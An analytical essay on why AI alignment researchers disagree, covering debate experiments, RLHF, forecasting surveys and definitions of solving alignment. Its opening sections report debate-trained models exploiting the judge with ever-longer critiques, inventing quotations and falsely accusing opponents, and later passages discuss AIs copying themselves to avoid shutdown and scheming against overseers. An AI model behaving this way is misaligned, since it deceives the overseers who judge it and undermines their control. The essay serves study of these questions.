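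This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as a training method, because debate prevented a failure that would otherwise have ruined the training. But without the word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and others, Alice's accuracy also rose while Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms.

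The training also did not produce an honest model. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end he rarely did, because he earned points only when Alice lost. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice and Bob are the same network, so the same model learned both to give more correct answers and to make false accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured, but he improved only slowly.

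They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers at the start, and training overcame that instruction. They called this a mild test, since an AI that had acquired a dishonest goal in earlier training might be harder to change. Nobody has yet shown that debate training reduces deception, or that it works on questions without a definite answer. A 2025 safety case sketch built on debate would need such evidence.

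*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that some errors in the judge's feedback can disproportionately harm learning through debate, and that having the AIs compete can be worse than having them cooperate. Another group used reinforcement learning to train language models for prover–estimator debate and found that the theory's assumptions systematically failed to hold.

### Opponents or partners?

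If success means an accurate judge, these results are a good reason to try cooperation. But Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents because nobody had a definition of honesty precise enough to reward directly, and they feared that two AIs rewarded together could agree on a consistent lie. An experiment with AIs that aren't trying to deceive anyone can't show whether that fear is justified.

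*When does debate help a weak judge* led to a dispute over what the word "debate" means. The researchers said they had strong evidence that debate could improve the way training allocates rewards. A commenter objected that they had tested just a "scaffolded grader", because nobody in it was trying to mislead the judge. Neither side disputed the data. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions under more pressure.

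Khan and colleagues' result on persuasive debaters led to a more factual dispute about how well picking the best of many arguments approximates reinforcement learning. One participant thought the approximation was very good. Another thought it matched only moderate amounts of training, and that real training could optimise much harder against the judge. The 2026 experiments favour the second view, since critics trained without a word limit soon learned to beat the judge by writing more.

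### Do hard questions break into checkable parts?

In a longer exchange, a critic imagined an inventor whose box supposedly produces electricity forever. Your boss believes the inventor, and you have to argue against the inventor's claim. You know that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't understand energy or entropy. The critic thought you would lose, because without those concepts your boss would have to examine every possible machine. A defender of debate replied that you could split your argument into claims, such as that energy is conserved and that the box has no endless source of it. The inventor would have to dispute one of them, and the debate would continue until it reached something your boss could test without understanding the rest.

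The critic and the defender were partly arguing about different things. The critic wanted to know whether real judges would get such questions right, while the defender pointed to the PSPACE theorem, which concerns perfect debaters and a judge chosen to suit the problem. The critic concluded that debate was not a solution to alignment, but the defender only wanted a way to align a series of AIs that are each only slightly ahead of their overseers.

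Supporters of debate don't all use the same criterion for success. One defender thought debate could produce good verdicts without giving the judge any understanding. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hoped that every answer people rely on would rest on cases where a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". A verdict that a judge reaches by testing one claim would satisfy the defender but not the speaker.

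The critic and the defender did find a factual disagreement. The defender didn't expect debaters to be so far ahead that a judge couldn't grasp their concepts even with unlimited time and explanation. The critic thought such gaps already exist between people. If the critic is right, splitting the argument won't help, because some pieces will still contain ideas the judge can't follow.

Barnes and Christiano had a related doubt. They distinguished knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, and debate is designed to check the first kind. An experienced physicist may be 90% sure of an answer because a certain approach has always worked, yet have no argument that a layperson could follow at every step. A large AI has learned from far more examples than any physicist, so much of what it knows may be like this.

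The mathematics experiments hardly test the question, because mathematical arguments split into steps unusually well and a single 150-word critique is far too short to explore a tree of claims. The physics debates are a better test, and they were discouraging even when the debater was honest. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out already had more than 20 claims before most branches reached anything a judge could decide. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

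## How far different goals explain the disputes

In each of the five disputes, the two sides had somewhat different goals and also different beliefs about AI. The last column of this table is a judgement about what they would still have argued over if they had agreed from the start on what the research had to achieve.

| Dispute | What each side wanted | Facts both accepted | Facts in dispute | Would disagreement survive a shared criterion? |
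|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI wanted a theory that explains why an AI will behave well. Critics wanted results that help with trained networks. | Existing theories of reasoning leave out things a real AI must deal with. | Whether a precise theory exists and would apply to trained networks; how promising other research is | Yes, nearly all of it |
| Amplification | Yudkowsky wanted one AI strong enough for a pivotal act. Christiano wanted a method that almost anyone could use at almost no extra cost. | A perfect imitation of a decent person would be safe, but nobody should count on getting one. | Whether imperfect imitations stay safe; whether people can split up hard thinking | Yes, nearly all of it |
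| Value learning | MIRI wanted an AI that people can correct even if it has learned the wrong values. Russell wanted one that learns the right values closely enough. | An AI that can't resolve its uncertainty acts as if it had one fixed goal. | Whether any prior that people can write leads an AI close to human values | Partly. It would end for assistants of limited power. |
| Human feedback | Defenders wanted a stopgap and a baseline for harder work. Critics wanted a method that lasts. | Simple RLHF will fail once people can't judge an AI's work. | How soon it will fail; how much it sped up dangerous AI | Partly. The argument over whether RLHF "counts" as progress would mostly end. |
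| Debate | Some supporters wanted a more accurate judge, or a guarantee that lies lose. Others wanted to learn whatever the AI knows. | Honesty wins between perfect debaters, but real ones can miss a flaw. | Whether hard questions break into parts a judge can check; whether training teaches AIs to exploit the judge | Partly. The question about checkable parts would remain. |

A shared criterion for success would not end any of the disputes. It would make the least difference to the arguments over agent foundations and amplification, where nobody had yet built anything that an ordinary user would want. An assistant, a chatbot or a more accurate judge is useful today, so its supporters can call it a success while its critics ask about superintelligence.

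The table depends on which exchanges it covers. Most of these were long conversations between a few people who knew each other's work well, and may not be typical of the field. Some researchers have also tried to identify the points of disagreement more systematically.

### Forty-three claims and eight raters

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how eight alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated them that August.

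About ten of the claims concern what an AI, or the alignment field, has to achieve. Claim 6, for example, is that somebody must use an aligned AI for a pivotal act. Claim 30 is that no output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world, which depends on how much power that takes. The other 33 or so are claims of fact, such as the claim that AI will not stop at human ability.

| The team's response | Claims of fact | Claims about what to aim for |
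|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | 0 |
| Most disagreement | 1 | 3 |
| Most divided | 10 | 6 |
| Not singled out | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 10 |

The sorting is rough, and a reader could reasonably move a few of the claims in the right-hand column (5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 24, 30, 38, 41 and 42). Even so, the team rejected or split over nine of the ten claims about aims, but only eleven of the 33 factual ones. The factual claims they accepted most readily were also alarming, including that a powerful enough unaligned AI could easily take over. They agreed with much of Yudkowsky's view of the danger but rejected much of what he says people have to do about it.

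When a reader asked whether the team's objection to pivotal acts was about facts or values, one member answered that it was mainly about facts. That answer weakens what at first looks like the best evidence so far that different goals explain the disputes. Most of the team thought the world was unlikely to need a sudden action by a small group. Some expected that people could end the dangerous period themselves by agreeing on restrictions and demonstrating the risks, perhaps with help from AI of limited ability. The team also disliked the idea for other reasons. One respondent thought it cast a tiny group as the world's saviours, when most people would probably oppose building such a dangerous AI in the first place.

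The team drew seven cruxes from the claims its members disagreed about most. They include whether capabilities will increase smoothly, whether AIs will become useful for alignment research before they become good at deception, and how much more an aligned AI will cost than an unaligned one. Only one of the seven, how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world, depends much on a person's goals.

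The ratings also did not capture disagreement about what a claim implied, which is separate from disagreement about goals or about whether the claim was true. On eight of the 43 claims, at least one respondent mostly agreed but added that the claim was misleading. Claim 14, for instance, was that some problems will first appear only when an AI is already dangerous. One respondent accepted this but thought researchers could create similar problems earlier and study those. The survey's organiser later wished the team had given each claim two scores, one for whether it was true and one for what it implied about the risk.

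Christiano had made a similar complaint in the list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky that he published soon after Yudkowsky's own list. He agreed that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering people and that researchers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then. Two of the DeepMind respondents pointed to this passage to explain their ratings. Christiano also rejected pivotal acts, and this disagreement about the aim was also one about how the future will go. He thought aligned AIs could lower the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to gain power.

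### Do the pessimists simply demand more?

At the start of his list, Yudkowsky denied that the disputes arise because pessimists want perfect safety and optimists will settle for less. He wrote that he was not asking for provable alignment or for an AI with exactly human values. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

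This standard requires very little confidence but a very capable AI. Many of Yudkowsky's opponents would call such an AI far too dangerous to use. So his pessimism does not come from a wish for certainty, although readers who see him reject one proposal after another could easily think it does.

Evidence from a wider group of people also suggests that final goals play a small part. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The September 2026 version of the paper covers 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions and found a contradiction in 82% of them. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

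| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disagreements about definitions account for the small remainder. Disagreements about values made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the arguments. In one pair, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI's capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements followed from that one.

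The method can pick up disputes about values. In arguments over AI companions, values made up about a third of the disagreements, although that sample was too small to rule out chance. More seriously, speakers across all the interviews left 42.5% of their premises about values and 39.7% of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The guests were also discussing how dangerous AI is and had little reason to say what a research agenda would have to achieve, so the study could easily miss the differences in success criteria that matter for alignment research.

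### Goals that rest on forecasts

In November 2021 Rohin Shah summarized Yudkowsky's arguments for his newsletter, and the two discussed the summary at length. Shah agreed that an AI able to carry out world-changing plans would have to reason about how to overcome obstacles, and that this reasoning is frightening. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons. He thought imperfect safety methods might raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal, an AI might end up with a good enough goal without much effort from anyone, and he expected people to coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest things.

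All three are beliefs about the world, and his acceptance of stopgaps depends on them. A method that works only up to a certain level of intelligence is valuable if AI below that level can do enough to end the danger. Shah thought a major crux was whether an AI that is not yet dangerous can do alignment research better than people. He expected AI to get there gradually, as its shallow rules of thumb became less shallow, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Yudkowsky replied that any AI able to do such research is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, whatever the method. If Yudkowsky is right, a stopgap would fail before it produced any benefit.

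Parts of the exchange were only about wording. Shah had written that Yudkowsky found it "plausible" but unlikely that narrow AI could save the world by doing alignment research. Yudkowsky objected that it was not plausible at all. Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles. Richard Ngo, whose position Shah was summarising, then explained that by "narrow AI" he had meant any AI not intelligent and independent enough to destroy the world, including quite general ones. These clarifications did not change anyone's view of the danger.

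Christiano's demand for competitiveness also seemed to rest on a forecast that progress would be gradual. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 review of Yudkowsky's list, reported that Christiano now thinks a slow takeoff is only 40% likely. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If the demand is a derived goal, this change should make him more willing to accept a slower but safer AI in the hands of a project with a large lead. Checking whether it has would be a useful test of whether the goal is derived.

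The forecasts also need definitions. In about 2018, another commenter called a fast takeoff implausible, by which they meant an AI improving itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable exists. That idea is much more extreme than Christiano's, and some people now say that MIRI never predicted it and only declined to rule it out. Two people could have agreed that takeoff would not be "fast" while expecting very different things, and could now disagree about which of them was right.

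### What counts as good evidence

Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued earlier in 2021 about Yudkowsky's theory of how powerful AIs will plan. Ngo asked for impressive predictions the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong demand. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody expects probability theory to lead to such discoveries, because it is a tool for thinking about whatever one has observed. He compared Ngo to someone who asks Newton to prove that calculus is powerful, when they should ask whether the planets move as the calculation assumes.

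Ngo answered that he could not ask the sensible question yet. The theory was in Yudkowsky's head, so Ngo could not tell whether it was precise or just a suggestive metaphor. He fell back on predictions because vague theories rarely produce good ones. The two could have wanted the same AI and still had this argument, because it concerned how much evidence a person needs before relying on a theory.

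Yudkowsky had his own complaint about standards, which is close to the hypothesis about unclear criteria. He thought optimists kept their plans so abstract that they could picture a different AI for each question. If asked how powerful an AI that "just helps people" would be, they imagine it designing microscopic factories, but if asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. He thought anyone who specified a single AI would see that it could not be both that powerful and that safe. It is fair to ask for a single specified AI in any proposal, including those for a pivotal act.

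A December 2022 discussion between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour involved all of these problems. Conjecture, the AI safety company Alfour worked for, published the transcript. Christiano expected between 5% and 50% of total investment to go into alignment, and Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano suspected that Alfour would look at most of the spending and decide it wasn't "real alignment". Alfour confirmed that this was his point and agreed that the percentage was a poor measure. They had much less trouble with a question that didn't use the word "alignment". Christiano guessed that concern about subtle but significant risks would delay AI by three to six months, and Alfour agreed.

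The remaining disagreement was about feedback. Alfour, who compared alignment to psychology and philosophy, thought ideas like corrigibility were too abstract for researchers to break into testable parts or agree on what they meant. He also expected AIs to start storing knowledge in new ways once they had real tools, such as in notes on the internet, where methods for looking inside a network would not find it. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study in the laboratory how an AI exploits its reward, and measure whether a remedy was likely to work on an AI capable of a coup. If AIs did learn to deceive their trainers, he thought researchers had a better than even chance of studying that in advance too.

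They also disagreed about what the problem includes. Alfour feared that even an aligned AI would become part of a larger, unaligned system of tools and other AIs. Christiano broadly agreed that techniques such as RLHF would not help with that, but he thought Alfour was just shifting the problem elsewhere. He argued that if each AI's overseers judge how its plans will affect later systems, something must go wrong at a particular step, and he wanted to know which. A shared criterion would have helped here, because Alfour could accept that a technique works on one AI and still think it leaves most of the danger in place.

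### Eight weeks of organised argument

The most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI risk kept the criterion fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in the spring of 2023 in which eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics studied their disagreement together. The worried group were experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and two were experts on AI risk or related fields.

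Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

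| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

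That sounds like very little, but a large effect was never likely. As an illustration of a fairly good crux, the institute describes a worried participant who starts at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, her estimate would fall to 6.2%. If it didn't, it would rise to 29.7%. Before she knows, her average has to stay where it is:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

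If she were confident the event would happen, she would already have lowered her estimate. People who disagree this strongly can hardly expect the answer to one question to make them agree.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will eventually arrive does not seem to explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI, such as the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450.

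The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that part of the disagreement came from deeper differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

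The participants estimated the likelihood of the same defined event, and their estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. This is evidence against the view that clearer goals would settle most arguments about AI. One reader objected that extinction and collapse are a poor proxy for bad outcomes, but a better definition would be unlikely to close a gap of that size. However, the organisers picked the participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how stubborn people are in general. Its disagreement was also between alarmed experts and forecasters who mostly did not work on AI safety, whereas the disputes over agendas are between people who all think the danger is worth working on.

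Different estimates did not always lead to different views about what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The imaginary Ana and Ben were the reverse case, since they agreed about a method's reliability but gave opposite verdicts on it.

### Were the disputes a waste of time?

Scientific arguments rarely end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists in many fields on whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory had shifted a little. These scientists had usually designed experiments together, which participants in alignment disputes have rarely done. It is unreasonable to expect an exchange of comments to change more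 minds than a joint experiment does.

The disputes have been quite a good source of new problems that are specific enough for other people to work on. Three came from attempts to explain what was wrong with someone's proposal: Yudkowsky's worry about optimising for X and only X, MIRI's argument about fully updated deference, and the question of whether people can split up any piece of thinking. The problem of obfuscated arguments is a less clear example, because debate's own supporters found it while trying to make debate work.

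Supporters also ran nearly all the experiments. Ought's relay of programmers and some of the work on splitting up physics questions tested points that Christiano and Yudkowsky explicitly disagreed about. Researchers would probably have run most of the experiments on debate and assistance games even without critics, because they need to know whether their methods work.

The disputes have a poor record of changing minds. Ngo came to accept something like the realism about rationality he had once criticised, and MIRI gave up on agent foundations as a way to get results in time, but it is hard to trace either change to an opponent's argument. Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, still said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He does think this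 outcome is plausible enough to justify a great deal of work on preventing it.

Expert opinion influenced funding more than argument did. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money in 2017 mainly because one respected researcher admired logical induction, though it still had doubts about MIRI's agenda. The DeepMind survey may have had more practical effect. About a year later, its organiser wrote that the team was working on basically all of the research directions the survey had suggested, such as better monitoring of capabilities, but the team might have chosen them anyway. The organiser had hoped that other groups would run the survey, but none seem to have done so.

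The comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* contain a small example of such an argument going well. Yudkowsky's eighth claim was that nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the skill carries over. The reviewer thought this had turned out wrong, since companies spend billions on training for particular skills and the gains mostly stay within those skills. A critic replied that training models on software engineering also improves their legal work. After some confusion over what Yudkowsky had meant, they arrived at the question of how much of the improvement from software training carries over to other tasks, which has a numerical answer. The AI companies have presumably measured this, but they rarely publish such results.

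The same discussion includes a less encouraging argument about who had better predicted the last few years. One participant credited a group of Yudkowsky's critics. Another mostly credited Christiano, while noting that he had lost a bet to Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The reviewer wished that Yudkowsky had named a level of understanding that tools for looking inside networks would never reach, so that his prediction could be graded. A commenter found one such forecast from September 2022, in a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky had bet the probability down to 25%.

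## Whether stating the target resolves disagreement

People can judge Yudkowsky's bet because the market's terms specify a date and a kind of discovery. Several researchers have tried to write an equally clear statement of what would count as solving alignment, which might let people judge research agendas the same way.

### Carlsmith's two definitions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published notes on the question in 2024 and a revised definition in 2025. He had gathered from his early reading that solving alignment meant building AIs that people would happily give almost any amount of power, but he came to think this was the wrong standard.

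The 2024 notes set four conditions. People must build superintelligent AI agents, avoid a "bad" AI takeover, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and be able to get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. The AIs don't have to share human values. It would be enough for people to keep them under control and get the work they wanted out of them.

In the 2025 version, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith replaced "bad takeover" with loss of control, in which AIs become the dominant actors on the planet by seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. In both versions, people only need to be able to use the benefits. If they could cure cancer with superintelligent help and decide not to, they have still solved the alignment problem.

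Carlsmith separates solving the problem from two other ways of keeping control:

| Outcome | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely use their main abilities? | Where the benefits could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | – | Weaker AIs, or enhanced human minds |
| Handling it | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks such as mathematics | Weaker AIs, or enhanced human minds |
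| Solving it | Yes | Yes | The agents themselves |

People are avoiding the problem for now, though Joe Carlsmith doubts that this will last much longer. He calls keeping control but missing the main benefits a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. With these terms, someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants to align it can agree that either plan might prevent a loss of control, and then argue about what a ban would sacrifice and how long it would hold.

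He also names five stricter standards and explains why he does not require them:

- **Safety at all scales** means being able to go on safely to the most powerful AI that is physically possible. Carlsmith would ask the first superintelligences for help with that. If they tried their hardest and failed, people working alone would have failed too.
- **Fully competitive safety** means keeping up with even the most reckless developer. He thinks it is enough to keep up with the rivals who actually exist.
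- **Permanent safety** means never losing control at any later time. He regards this as trying to control the future too tightly.
- **Near-term safety** means not losing control in roughly the first few decades. He leaves this out to keep his subject technical.
- **Complete alignment** means that the AI shares all the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. People need this only if nobody can restrain or correct a superintelligence and any small error in its values would ruin the future. He takes neither for granted.

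Carlsmith's target does not include near-term safety, so a company could solve the alignment problem and everyone could still lose control the next day to an AI that someone else had already released. Carlsmith accepts this consequence. Yudkowsky's pivotal act and Christiano's demand for competitiveness are both meant to prevent it, so neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could treat Carlsmith's target as sufficient.

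One reader pointed out that Carlsmith's focus on the lower end of superintelligence depends on beliefs about how AI will develop, and that the notes barely discuss those beliefs. His plan needs enough time for the first superintelligences to help with the next ones. If a far stronger system followed within days, their help would come too late, so his modest target is partly a derived goal.

### What his readers disputed

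One commenter asked Carlsmith about a future in which AIs with strange goals receive legal rights and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and political power, while humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith answered that he would call this a takeover, and a bad one if it led to a future of very little value. He added that, because of the question, he was now leaning towards counting only uncooperative power-seeking. By 2025 he had made that change and no longer counted power that people give up voluntarily as lost control, though he wrote that the outcome could still be bad. So if those AIs went on to build a nearly worthless future, alignment would have failed under his first definition but not under his second.

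Other readers thought the target depended on unsettled questions in ethics. But Carlsmith had argued that solving alignment does not require a great philosophical achievement, because people treat each other decently every day without knowing what anyone would value after ideal reflection. For harder questions, they could consult an honest AI. Someone might ask it, for example, what ten copies of herself would conclude after a long debate. Carlsmith thought the answers to enough such questions would tell her everything about her reflective values, and she would then have to choose which answers to trust.

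A commenter replied that this is itself a theory of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, and that if correct, it is the kind of philosophical achievement Carlsmith hoped to do without. The commenter was very uncertain about metaethics and did not want humanity to bet the universe on one theory. The commenter added that everyday decency works only because people rarely push each other into radically new circumstances.

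Readers disagreed about what it means for an AI to do what its user intends, even though asking only for that might seem safer. One assumed that it must mean following the values the user would hold on reflection. Another disagreed, because he intends to keep the money in his bank account even if a clever argument could eventually persuade him to give it away. A third wrote that an AI making long-term plans has to interpret what people want, and that developers who refuse to choose an interpretation will get one anyway. This last claim seems right for ambitious value learning, but much less so for narrow value learning.

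Another reader objected that, under Carlsmith's definition, the problem could count as solved even if people restrained AIs only by extreme measures. The reader wanted to exclude any control much harsher than people now accept for humans. Carlsmith conceded that "solved" is an odd word to use when the AIs would kill their owners at the first good opportunity. He wondered whether he should talk about the risk from power-seeking AI instead of "the alignment problem", which amounts to Chalmers's test of banning the word. But he doubted that treatment of humans was the right comparison, because the answer depends on whether AIs can be wronged, and how. In 2025 he warned that if they can, nearly every technique he discusses raises serious moral questions.

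Two readers rejected the aim of keeping AI from taking over. One thought that a superintelligent adviser would be in charge whatever its title, because its advice could steer people anywhere. The other expected that if many people controlled powerful AIs, the most vicious of them would eventually win, so handing the future to an aligned AI was the least bad option. Both chose their target because of a forecast, so Carlsmith, who considers a benign takeover a last resort, could not have won either of them over by defining his terms better.

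### Defining the research instead

In 2024 Richard Ngo tried to define alignment research without defining success. He thought people could not sort research by its effects, because the effects are hard to predict and researchers disagree about which ones are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research they will consider useless or harmful.

Ngo proposed two properties that people can look for in the work itself. One is a focus on worst-case behaviour instead of average performance, meaning rare misbehaviour, especially when a model predicts that nobody will notice. The other is an attempt to understand a model's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. Ngo compared most machine learning researchers to the behaviourist psychologists of the 1950s, who studied how rewards shape what animals do and thought that science could not study what goes on in animals'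 heads. He classes research with both properties as alignment research and research with neither as capabilities research, with a spectrum between them. Work on narrow applications falls outside this spectrum.

One commenter preferred to define alignment research by the researcher's goal, as research mainly about how to make AIs aligned. Ngo replied that this could include a company team that trains a more powerful model to study it, and that readers would have to learn a researcher's motives before they could classify a paper. He thought that funders who used the definition would reward people for expressing the right opinions. The commenter answered that funders should look at whether the proposed work seems useful, and that he was only advising researchers on what to work on.

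Their test case was Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Ngo thought Olah had done more for alignment than almost anyone, while a third participant thought Olah's work was nearly irrelevant to alignment and blamed Olah's motives. Nobody disputed what his research involved, so Ngo's two properties could not settle the matter. Earlier in the discussion, Ngo had agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible it is. Including feasibility is sensible, but it brings back the arguments about what will work that his definition was supposed to avoid. Another commenter doubted that the definition should focus on deep learning, because there might be a better way to build AI.

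Participants also discussed who had first called existing chatbots "aligned". One traced the habit to OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, and another found it in an OpenAI paper from 2021.

### Three meanings that can conflict

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that "AI alignment" now has at least three meanings, and that progress on one can set back another. For each meaning, they ask what people are aligning, and to what.

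| Meaning | What people are aligning | When an AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | It does less well than its developers want |
| Social judiciousness | AI in use, together with its social setting | It creates or worsens harmful social trends |
| Takeover avoidance | The aims of very capable future AI | It works towards undesirable effects in the world |

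A recommendation system that maximises clicks may be reliable at its task and still make people addicted or divided. Reducing a chatbot's false statements is good for society, since fewer people will repeat them. But someone worried about takeover may object that the same change helps the AI understand its own situation, which a scheming AI could use against its overseers. People who welcome the change mostly fear incompetent AI, while those who object fear competent AI with the wrong aims.

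There is also a difference between checking that an AI does what people want and checking that it does nothing they don't want. Let W(a) mean that the developers want action a, and D(a) that the AI does it. Then

∀a (D(a) → W(a)) and ∀a (¬W(a) → ¬D(a))

are logically equivalent. In practice, though, developers check the first on a fixed task, such as a mathematics test, and can't list everything that would violate the second. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for instance, made things up more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. Training that raises mathematics scores can therefore look like progress on one check and a step back on the other.

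Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Keep policy aims, such as preserving human work, separate from the properties of a model that an experiment can test.
2. Acknowledge differences of method, especially over how much speculation is acceptable.
3. State what is being aligned and to what, and have conferences assign reviewers accordingly.
4. Use narrower terms for what an experiment measures, such as "preference alignment".
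5. Explain the different meanings to policymakers. The EU's AI Act does not distinguish them, so an auditor could test for demographic bias when the real worry is whether an AI can copy itself.

They also reject the suggestions that all these disagreements are about values and that one broad concept covers every meaning, replying that no single ideal can cover aims that conflict. They add that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another meaning must find a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. But a researcher could think a takeover fairly likely and still work on bias, because she doesn't expect today's research to prevent it or cares more about people whom AI is already harming. Still, the disagreement is surely partly factual.

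The second objection is that the three aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues grant that some measures serve all three, such as removing dangerous material from training data, but they ask for an argument that this is typical. They have not shown that conflict is typical either. They propose measuring how often a reduction in false statements also improves the skills an AI would need for scheming. Until someone does this, nobody knows how large the conflict is. The third objection is that they offer no data. They answer that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can collect any.

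These distinctions help explain the dispute over RLHF, but much less of the other disputes. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Russell and MIRI's researchers all worried mainly about losing control of very capable AI, and they still disagreed.

### Is alignment the wrong target?

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) goes further and argues that nobody should treat alignment as a solvable problem. It argues that alignment is ill-defined, that it is unsolvable where people can define it, and that it would not be enough where they can solve it.

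Großmann supports the first step by arguing that human values conflict and change, and that AI itself may change them. He also warns against judging by results. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people would have called it aligned. If transformers later did great harm, they might call the same AI misaligned for the same invention. This is a good reason to fix the target in advance, as he recommends, but it does not show that every target is ill-defined. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that an AI should not copy itself to other computers against its developers' orders, and Carlsmith's definition mostly relies on cases this clear.

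For the second step, Großmann cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a safety requirement. These are "for all" results, in Rice and Manheim's terms, but a developer needs only one program that people can check. Großmann accepts that restricted problems may be solvable and denies only that people can have general guarantees in an open-ended world, which a stopgap doesn't require.

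His point about rare failures is harder to answer. If an AI does something harmful once in a million uses, ten million uses will produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A company can survive ten leaked passwords, but a one-in-a-million rate is far too high if a single failure could let an AI take over.

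In the third step, Großmann argues that well-behaved AIs can do harm together. In one study he cites, groups of AI agents built from models trained on Anthropic's written principles met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. In any case, Carlsmith had already written that solving alignment in his sense is far from enough. Großmann's main example of someone who thinks it is enough is MIRI, which wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment. But MIRI could think a solution is necessary without thinking it is sufficient.

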